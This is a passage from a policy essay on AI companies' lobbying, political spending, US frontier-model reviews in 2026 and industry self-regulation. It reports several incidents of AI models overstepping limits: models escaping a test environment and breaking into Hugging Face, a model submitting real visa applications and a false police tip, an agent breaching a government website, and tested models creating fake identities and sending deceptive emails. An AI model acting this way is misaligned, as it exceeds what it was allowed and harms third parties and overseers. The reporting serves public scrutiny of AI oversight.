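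Microsoft publicly proposed licences in 2023, but the *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were urging senators to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote in 2025 that proposals like this reflected how seriously Congress took the issue (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). He said OpenAI supported "a strong, national approach" and would take direction from Congress.

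Anthropic publicly opposed the ban, but it did not at first support the RAISE Act. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark said the company had not taken a position on the bill, and he worried that it might hurt smaller companies. A year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the act among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. New York had narrowed the bill in the meantime, so the company may have preferred the later version.

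Private negotiations can also give one company an advantage. In September 2026 California enacted Adam's Law, named after a teenager who took his own life after using ChatGPT. It requires chatbot companies to protect users, especially children, and makes them liable if they fail to take reasonable measures. Forlini reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in discussions about the bill, some of which were tense. Anthropic obtained an exemption because it does not allow users under 18.

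A company that does not serve children has a good argument for being exempt from rules about children. But the law also concerns adults' mental health, and a ban on young users does not by itself keep them out. OpenAI ended up publicly praising the law, while a competitor escaped it. An outsider could not have worked out which of them had to comply from either company's public support for safety rules.

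### Why OpenAI and Anthropic asked for more in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026) in Internetua.

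On 9 September, Lehane asked Congress for a longer list of requirements. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that it included:

- common methods for testing models and for independent assessments;
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents;
- compulsory monitoring for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers intended;
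- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls;
- tests of a model's alignment that the developer must complete before release.

OpenAI also backed four California bills, on subjects such as auditing standards and biological threats. It called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules that Congress could later turn into a national standard. A year earlier it had argued that separate state rules would confuse companies and cost too much. Less than a week after writing to Congress, Lehane supported the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for such a federal requirement.

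Anthropic was also asking for stricter rules than before. In the June essay, Amodei proposed that the government regulate frontier models roughly as it regulates aircraft. Outside specialists would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a dangerous release. The proposal comes close to licensing, although Amodei wanted to limit the power to those four dangers and protect companies from political favouritism.

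The threshold would determine which models the tests cover. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the tests would not cover those models if Congress copied California's figure. Someone looking for self-interest should therefore look more at how the threshold changes during negotiations than at the promise of compulsory tests.

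On 12 September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He said Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and he wanted governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. He proposed that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

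Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reports across countries, with the United States leading.

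Trent thinks slowing the frontier would protect the leading companies from competitors. Amodei wrote that coordination would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Whether a slowdown would also protect them from newcomers depends on whom the limit covers. Suppose the leading companies' models are a year ahead of a newcomer's. If everyone has to slow down equally, the newcomer neither falls further behind nor catches up. If the limit applies only to the most capable models, the newcomer can keep improving at full speed until it reaches them, and the incumbents would lose much of their lead.

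Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of commercial competition but doubts that the industry can restrain itself. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. He also objects to comparing outside evaluators to bank supervisors, who can rely on government penalties.

Other critics think Anthropic has asked for too little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed laws on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and the speed of AI progress. He still considered a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. In Yandle's terms, both the Baptists and the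 bootleggers may want audits, but only the Baptists can comfortably ask for a rule that would stop the companies from building their next product. Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause, including the risk that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, could still be right.

### How much the companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to *Financial Times* figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. OpenAI's spending had almost doubled in a year and Anthropic's had almost tripled. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in previous years.

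OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter, more than half of their combined total. Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia that quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* connects a wider rise in third-quarter spending with criticism of the industry from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

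These totals cover all of a company's federal lobbying, including on data centres, taxes and export controls. In American lobbying reports, companies must list the bills and subjects they lobbied on, but not which side they took. The figures therefore show that OpenAI and Anthropic are more active in Washington than they used to be, but not whether they want stricter rules. They also exclude lobbying at the state level, where legislators passed the first frontier AI laws.

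### The Manhattan primary

AI companies and investors have spent much more on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state AI laws, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its donors include Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Meta has its own political groups. The *New York Times* reported that month that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

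The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, where one candidate was Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary, according to the Associated Press report *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Groups that Anthropic partly funded spent more than $10 million to support him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, promised another $3.5 million.

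The two sides had spent $17.6 million on this one primary, about three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in six months. Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either AI company on how to protect children, jobs or the environment (Bedayn, Beaumont and Lodhi, 2026, *Mamdani proves his power in New York House races*).

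The result is weak evidence of whether the attacks worked, because Bores's supporters outspent his opponents, Lasher had the backing of Democratic leaders, and several other well-known candidates were running. But the attacks may have influenced politicians elsewhere even if they did not decide the race. Bores warned that they would deter legislators who wanted to regulate AI, although Anthropic's response also showed that such a legislator could attract millions of dollars in support.

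Leading the Future says it supports regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead. Its attacks on the sponsor of one of the country's strictest AI laws suggest that its donors did not want strict rules to keep out competitors. Brockman's donations also seem inconsistent with OpenAI's support for the final version of the RAISE Act six months before the primary. The donations were personal, however, so they do not prove that the company's support was insincere.

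Anthropic's spending does not fit the entry-protection theory well either. The RAISE Act exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so Anthropic has to comply and most start-ups do not. Anthropic could still benefit from a reputation for safety, which might attract customers and employees. It may also have wanted to show other politicians that it would defend its allies.

### Protection, avoidance or real concern?

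The record from 2024 and 2025 suggests that most of the companies were trying to avoid regulation more than to use it to keep out new competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a strict bill that would have applied to few start-ups. Microsoft, Google and Meta then lobbied to stop states from regulating AI at all. Some of the 2026 requests may serve the same purpose. After California and New York passed laws and the public grew more worried, a company could expect further rules whether it wanted them or not, and could try to make them cheaper to comply with by helping to write them.

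AI companies may have sought protection from new competitors, especially through the licensing proposals of 2023 and the limits on AI progress they discussed in 2026. But the evidence is mostly that they had a motive. No company has published a plan to use safety rules against its competitors, and the American laws that companies have supported place their heaviest duties on the largest developers.

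Some of the concern AI executives express is probably sincere. Altman wrote in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that governments should regulate the development of superhuman AI. Amodei worked on AI risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Neither could have invented his worries to protect a company he did not yet run. But an executive can sincerely fear AI and still prefer, perhaps without noticing, the safety rule that costs his own company least.

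A company's motives would be clearer if it had to choose between two rules that were equally good for safety. Suppose Congress is considering two ways of paying for the same independent audits. Under the first, every developer pays $20 million a year. Under the second, the largest developers pay for everyone's audits, at $60 million each. A large company that wants to keep out newcomers should support the first and fight the second. One that wants to avoid regulation should try to stop or delay either version once it looks likely to pass. One that mainly wants the audits may complain about the price but should keep supporting the bill either way.

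The FRONTIER Act may provide a similar test, because OpenAI has supported only parts of it. The most informative evidence would be the changes companies request in private as the bill nears a vote, particularly changes to who is exempt, who pays and who can sue. Legislators could publish those requests.

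## How officials gain from discretion: the US reviews of frontier models in 2026

An official who can delay a product may gain from that power without using it, because the company may offer something to avoid the delay. In 2026 the US government acquired this kind of power over frontier models. It made Anthropic withdraw two models, asked OpenAI to limit the release of another, and agreed on an unpublished framework for future reviews. There is no public evidence that any official traded leniency for a benefit, but the secrecy would make such a deal hard to detect.

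### Paying to be left alone

Stigler and Krueger described firms that pay for favours. In 1987 Fred McChesney, an economist and lawyer, pointed out that firms may also pay politicians not to harm them, which he called rent extraction. A politician proposes a price control, a tax or a strict rule, waits for the affected firms to respond, and then drops or softens the measure. Firms are most exposed when they have already spent money they cannot recover, as an AI developer has after training a model.

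Suppose a new model will earn its developer $10 million a day until competitors catch up, and an official can delay its release by 30 days. The delay would cost the company $300 million. If the company sees a 20 percent chance that the official will impose it, the expected loss is $60 million, and the company would make concessions worth up to that amount to remove the risk. It might offer a donation, a discount on a government contract or a change the official wants made to the model.

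But the official cannot easily promise to leave the company alone. If the same threat could return next month, so that paying only cuts the risk from 20 to 10 percent, the payment is worth just $30 million to the company. Companies will also stop believing an official who never carries out a threat, so rent extraction works best when officials occasionally punish someone.

McChesney's best-known evidence concerns used cars. In 1981 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule requiring dealers to tell buyers about major defects they knew of. Congress had recently given itself the power to veto the agency's rules, and it vetoed this one in 1982. The dealers' association gave money to 89 percent of the legislators who supported the veto and ran for re-election that year, but to only 22 percent of those who opposed it.

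The dealers may have rewarded legislators who already agreed with them. The events also fit weakening capture, if the public needed the rule. Either way, an outsider sees a proposed rule, some donations and then no rule. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to know whether the politicians had originally wanted the rule.

In the early 1990s, while Bill Clinton was criticising the cost of medicines, many drug companies promised to keep price increases in line with inflation. Sara Ellison and Catherine Wolfram later found signs that companies had coordinated to hold increases down. Congress never passed price controls, but the threat of them seems to have changed what companies did. The benefit went to people who bought medicines, and politicians gained at most some credit for it.

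The low level of corporate donations counts against the theory. Many of the largest American companies have no political action committee, which would be odd if threats reliably produced money. But donation figures would not show whether officials were getting concessions other than money.

### A voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The White House drafted an executive order on such models, but President Trump declined to sign it in May. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it more widely. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final version allowed 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

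Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified assessment of its cyber abilities.
- The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
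- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order justifies this on the grounds that advanced AI creates new national security problems and that early access would help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences. The order also criticises "overly burdensome regulation" and states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence.

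The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. The review would miss dangers if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find them. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* adds that the 30 days end when the developer may share the model with trusted partners, not with the public, and that the order does not limit how long those partners can have exclusive access.

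### Anthropic loses two models and OpenAI holds one back

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Export controls restrict which technology foreigners may receive, and the Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from public access until 1 July.

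The government did not use the process in its own order. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the decision apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Officials had not run a formal test or set a threshold for what was too dangerous. They acted after the release, so customers lost models they were already using.

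Anthropic was also in a dispute with the administration. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk" after a disagreement over a contract. Transformer could not tell whether officials wanted to protect the public or punish a company they disliked. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, is very critical of the administration but concedes that the June action may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same.

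On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of customers, saying the government had asked it to do so. It told the government who the customers were. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted under pressure and that the government had vetted the customers. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch.

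The order made the review voluntary, so OpenAI could have refused, but two weeks earlier it had seen a competitor lose its two best models. McChesney would expect a threat to work this way, with one visible punishment making the next company more willing to agree. The only things the government is known to have obtained, though, were a 12-day delay and a list of customers, neither of which obviously enriched anyone.

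### A rulebook that most developers cannot read

On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies at the White House. The companies agreed to a framework for the reviews, but the administration said it would not publish the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described parts of it based on accounts from people familiar with the discussions. The table combines her reporting with the text of the June order.

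| Question | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Who decides whether the review covers a model? | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
| How do officials test it? | With a classified benchmark of cyber abilities |
| Which models count? | Reportedly closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, without a clear definition of either condition |
| Who reviews them? | Reportedly a mixture of officials, not a single agency |
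| How long does it take? | Up to 30 days, with a model that is almost ready for launch |
| Who gets early access? | "Trusted partners", with no public list or criteria |
| What happens if a developer refuses? | The order sets no penalty |

During a review, the model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees would have limited access to it. This could matter a great deal to a company that uses its newest model to build the next one.

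The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which spares their developers a 30-day wait and could help them catch up with the leaders. But Nolan reports that some people think exclusion could hurt these developers by pushing customers towards closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

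Smaller developers also object that only a few companies took part. A developer that cannot read the framework does not know how capable its next model can be before the NSA takes an interest, so it cannot plan for the delay. Trusted-partner status raises a similar problem, since a partner could use the best models before its competitors. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of being chosen, which makes selection the kind of contest Tullock modelled.

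Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued for it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms for companies in a related cybersecurity programme, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes.

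On 30 October the government refused to release any of its 30 records on the AI framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of the documents, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged communications such as internal deliberations. The privilege exemption is surprising because officials discussed the framework with companies on 4 August, though they may only have described it to them. As of 5 December, there is no sign that the administration has published the framework.

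### "Not optional"

In late September Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, and signed a nonbinding accord with the heads of leading AI companies. The companies promised internal controls and audits. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

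Less than two weeks later, Anthropic told the government that models it was testing had misused government websites. One had instructions to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the State Department's real form and submitted it, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

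On 9 October the task force said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Its leaders told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that "this notification and remediation process is not optional." They called it a national security obligation but did not name a penalty or cite a law.

The task force had good reason to want these reports. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no federal law clearly requires them, and none of the recent escapes by AI models has clearly met the narrow definition of a critical safety incident in California's law. Companies have not always volunteered the information promptly. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had breached a government health statistics website, and then emailed a general public inbox.

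But companies could not know from the statement which incidents to report, how quickly, or what would happen if they failed to. Officials could decide all of this afterwards, and might be more lenient with companies they liked. One of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies.

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, in charge of building a reporting system, but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In mid-November the task force softened its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that it urged agencies to limit, for at least the next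 12 months, the liability of companies that report incidents.

Officials made a threat in October and offered relief in November, which could be read as rent extraction, but regulators also commonly offer leniency to learn about accidents. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a scheme run by NASA can avoid some penalties, because aviation officials would rather hear about a near miss than punish it.

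On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the September accord, which is still nonbinding. One deadline gives companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). On the same day the Justice Department published nine pages of guidance on how existing laws apply to companies' use of AI, and said it would not act as a "general regulator" of the technology (Smalley, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, 2026).

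### Capture, power or security?

If the leading companies had captured this process to keep out competitors, it should have burdened their rivals more than themselves, and parts of it might have. The order directs agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. Just Security argues that companies with good access to the White House can gain more from informal discretion than from a comprehensive law, and that "trusted partner" status would strengthen their position.

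However, the June action took two products away from a leading company, and the request to OpenAI delayed a release by another. The framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art closed models, so most small developers escape the review. None of this fits the simple form of capture, in which incumbents use regulation to keep out new firms. No competitor was obviously behind the June action either. Amazon, whose report apparently prompted it, is a major investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI faced limits two weeks later. The cut from 90 days to 30 looks more like capture that weakens regulation, but it harmed the public only if officials needed the extra time.

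Officials' own interests explain more about the 2026 reviews. The administration promised not to create a licensing system, then decided company by company when three leading models could reach the public. It kept the criteria secret, so outsiders can't check whether it applies them equally. The White House may also have extended its influence over the testers. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

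The Center for American Progress describes a worse hypothetical case, in which a president holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but under the current arrangement the public might never find out if it did.

The administration has also shown restraint. It let Anthropic's models return after 19 days, asked for no new budget in the June order, and proposed no new rules in October. This is evidence against the idea that agencies always want to grow, but it is consistent with rent extraction, since McChesney's theory predicts that officials will threaten companies and then hold back. A theory that fits both harsh and lenient behaviour is hard to refute, so anyone who believes it applies here should be able to say what officials received in return.

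*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) discusses Altman's suggestion that the US government could own 5 percent of OpenAI. The stake is a possible example of a gain from officials' discretion, but there is no evidence linking the suggestion to the review of GPT-5.6. Altman presented it as a way to share the profits from AI with the public, and it would probably need approval from Congress.

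Officials are also divided among themselves. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" that the task force has to reconcile. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* saw the June order as a win for officials worried about safety over those who wanted faster development. Some of the government's inconsistency may simply reflect which faction had more influence at the time.

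In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and a GPT-5.6 model with internet access and some safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. American officials could not have known this in June, but the results make their concern about the two models look reasonable.

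Security concerns can also justify some of the secrecy. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train their models to score below the threshold, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the government. But security concerns seem a weaker reason to withhold the legal authority for the framework or the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

Security concerns do not easily explain the treatment of open-weight models either. Nolan notes that the models that most worry US officials include open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American review could hardly reach those, but it could include American open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release.

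Officials probably responded to a real danger and chose methods that left them as free as possible to decide each case. An official with no selfish motive could prefer discretion to fixed rules because they expect AI to change quickly, but a less scrupulous successor would inherit the same discretion.

### The case for a civilian agency

Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, thinks that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The bill, whose audit requirement OpenAI supports, would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal system with several tiers of duties. Any developer that crossed a computing threshold would immediately face transparency and incident-reporting requirements, whatever its revenue. Heavier duties would depend partly on how much a developer spends on AI, and about five companies would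 be in the top tier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*.

A law with published criteria would make threats less valuable. In the earlier example, a company would pay up to $60 million to avoid a 20 percent risk of a 30-day delay. If a court could end an unjustified delay after 10 days, the company would lose at most $100 million and would pay only up to $20 million to avoid the risk. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a dangerous model temporarily, if it discloses the action and courts can review it. Congress might also have the power to override the decision.

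Some bills would move these decisions to a civilian agency, but Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make the NSA's review compulsory and add penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than most civilian agencies, but it is used to working in secret.

A civilian agency would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require the Commerce Department's centre to test models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through without finishing its tests. If the law instead made developers wait, the same staff shortage would cause delays like those at the FDA before 1992.

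Just Security doubts that a mandatory system would help, because it might make the leading companies' privileges permanent. The Civil Aeronautics Board, a civilian agency operating under a statute, kept out new trunk airlines for four decades. The James Madison Institute, which favours free markets, warns that even a well-designed choke point will become a political tool for later administrations, and would prefer voluntary testing by the Commerce Department. But in June the Commerce Department forced two models off the market under existing laws. Even if Congress passes no licensing law, the government will keep that power unless Congress limits it.

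## When the industry writes and enforces its own standards

Companies can regulate themselves without waiting for Congress. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do this through a new body that would set safety standards for frontier AI. Others would prefer that the government license several private regulators, which would compete for developers' business. Both approaches would rely on technical experts, many of whom work for companies that the standards could help or harm.

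### Two standards that companies turned against rivals

A boiler can explode if its water runs low, so many boilers have a device that cuts off the fuel. McDonnell & Miller had led the American market for these devices for decades when Hydrolevel, a much smaller firm, introduced a version with a time delay. In 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, from McDonnell & Miller.

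The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted, and volunteers from industry interpreted it. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller, which made boiler safety devices, was vice chairman of the committee responsible for them. He and his colleagues met the committee's chairman and planned a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay was acceptable. The society's staff passed the letter to the same chairman, who replied on the society's letterhead that a delay could be dangerous. McDonnell & Miller used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's competing device, which had a time delay.

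Hydrolevel sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, even though its leaders had not approved the scheme. Customers trusted the letter because it came from the society, and the Court thought the risk of damages would make the society supervise its volunteers more carefully.

The other case concerned conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was due to vote on whether to permit plastic conduit in its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. One of its expert panels had already approved the change. Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The recruits included a sales director's wife and employees who had nothing to do with electrical products. Group leaders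 with walkie-talkies told them how to vote, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

The steel companies spent a little over $100,000, or roughly $435 per recruit. A jury found that one plastic conduit maker lost $3.8 million as a result, and antitrust law tripled the damages. The association's board had found that the steel companies got around its rules without breaking them. Allied Tube argued that it was only lobbying, because governments would adopt the code. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the legal protection for lobbying governments did not cover packing a private meeting whose voters had money at stake.

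Both victims won, but Hydrolevel waited about a decade for the Supreme Court's decision and the conduit maker eight years. An AI developer whose new model may be out of date within months would get much less from such a lawsuit.

### What antitrust law allows

Despite these cases, American courts usually accept private standards. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) counts about 600 private standard-setting organisations in the United States. Courts generally judge them under the "rule of reason", which requires a challenger to show that the organisation has market power and that its standard actually limits competition on price or quality. In one leading case, a court upheld a foundation's standards for commercial refrigerators. It said a manufacturer would have to show discrimination in favour of its competitors, or conduct that was plainly unreasonable and anticompetitive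 as a whole.

Hovenkamp prefers a properly designed standards body to legislation, which he considers too political and too slow. Members could agree not to release a product the body had found unsafe, and insurers could refuse to cover it. But he doubts that a bare agreement between competitors to restrain innovation would work. Profit-maximising companies would choose the amount of innovation that suited them, which he expects to be much less than the public would want.

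An agreement among AI companies not to release a model until it passes a published test of whether it helps people make biological weapons looks like a safety standard, while an agreement to release no more than two models a year looks like a cartel, even if the companies want more time for safety work. Many real proposals would fall between the two. A test can also exclude competitors if the leading companies design it around their own products, for example by assuming that every developer can monitor its users.

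### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the organisation would have to pay for scarce experts and a lot of computing. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan by then, and Constantin (2026) found in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that they agreed on independent testing but not on the federal government's role.

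Private talks had begun before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight.

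Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted a body under federal supervision. That plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The fullest public account, in Chinese, is 李 (2026), *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It blames opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and says the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

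The Authority would have four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before their release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- working out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's testing centre. Some members thought the centre lacked the resources to run enough tests.

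Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and technology advisers to both Trump and Biden. Two candidates for scientific adviser had closer ties to the Authority's work. Beth Barnes runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and might need the Authority's certification. Paul Christiano, who once led AI safety at the American testing institute, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The working group had not approached everyone on the list.

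The Authority would also decide which models count as frontier models and therefore need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably not be in the first group, although they could be included later if their models became capable enough. This would spare them some costs, but companies outside the Authority might have little say over standards that would eventually apply to them. Some people in the industry already worry that open-weight developers would struggle to take part.

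The founders hoped to open the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By 5 December there was no public sign that it had opened, and they had not announced its enforcement powers.

### The stockbrokers' regulator

The model for the Authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. Its members pay for it, but it is not purely private. Federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

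The record of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows why this supervision matters. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded stocks on Nasdaq, where dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, so someone who bought and then sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to that gap instead of perhaps $125.

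The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The association agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give outsiders at least half the seats on its board.

Self-regulation failed in this case until professors spotted the pattern in public data and a government agency forced changes. The planned AI body would have no equivalent of the SEC above it, at least at first. Outsiders would also have more trouble noticing problems, because companies do not publish most of their safety tests.

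### A "morally binding" promise

On 29 September, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a nonbinding accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of protection. Developers should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and make an independent committee of the board responsible for fixing any problems.

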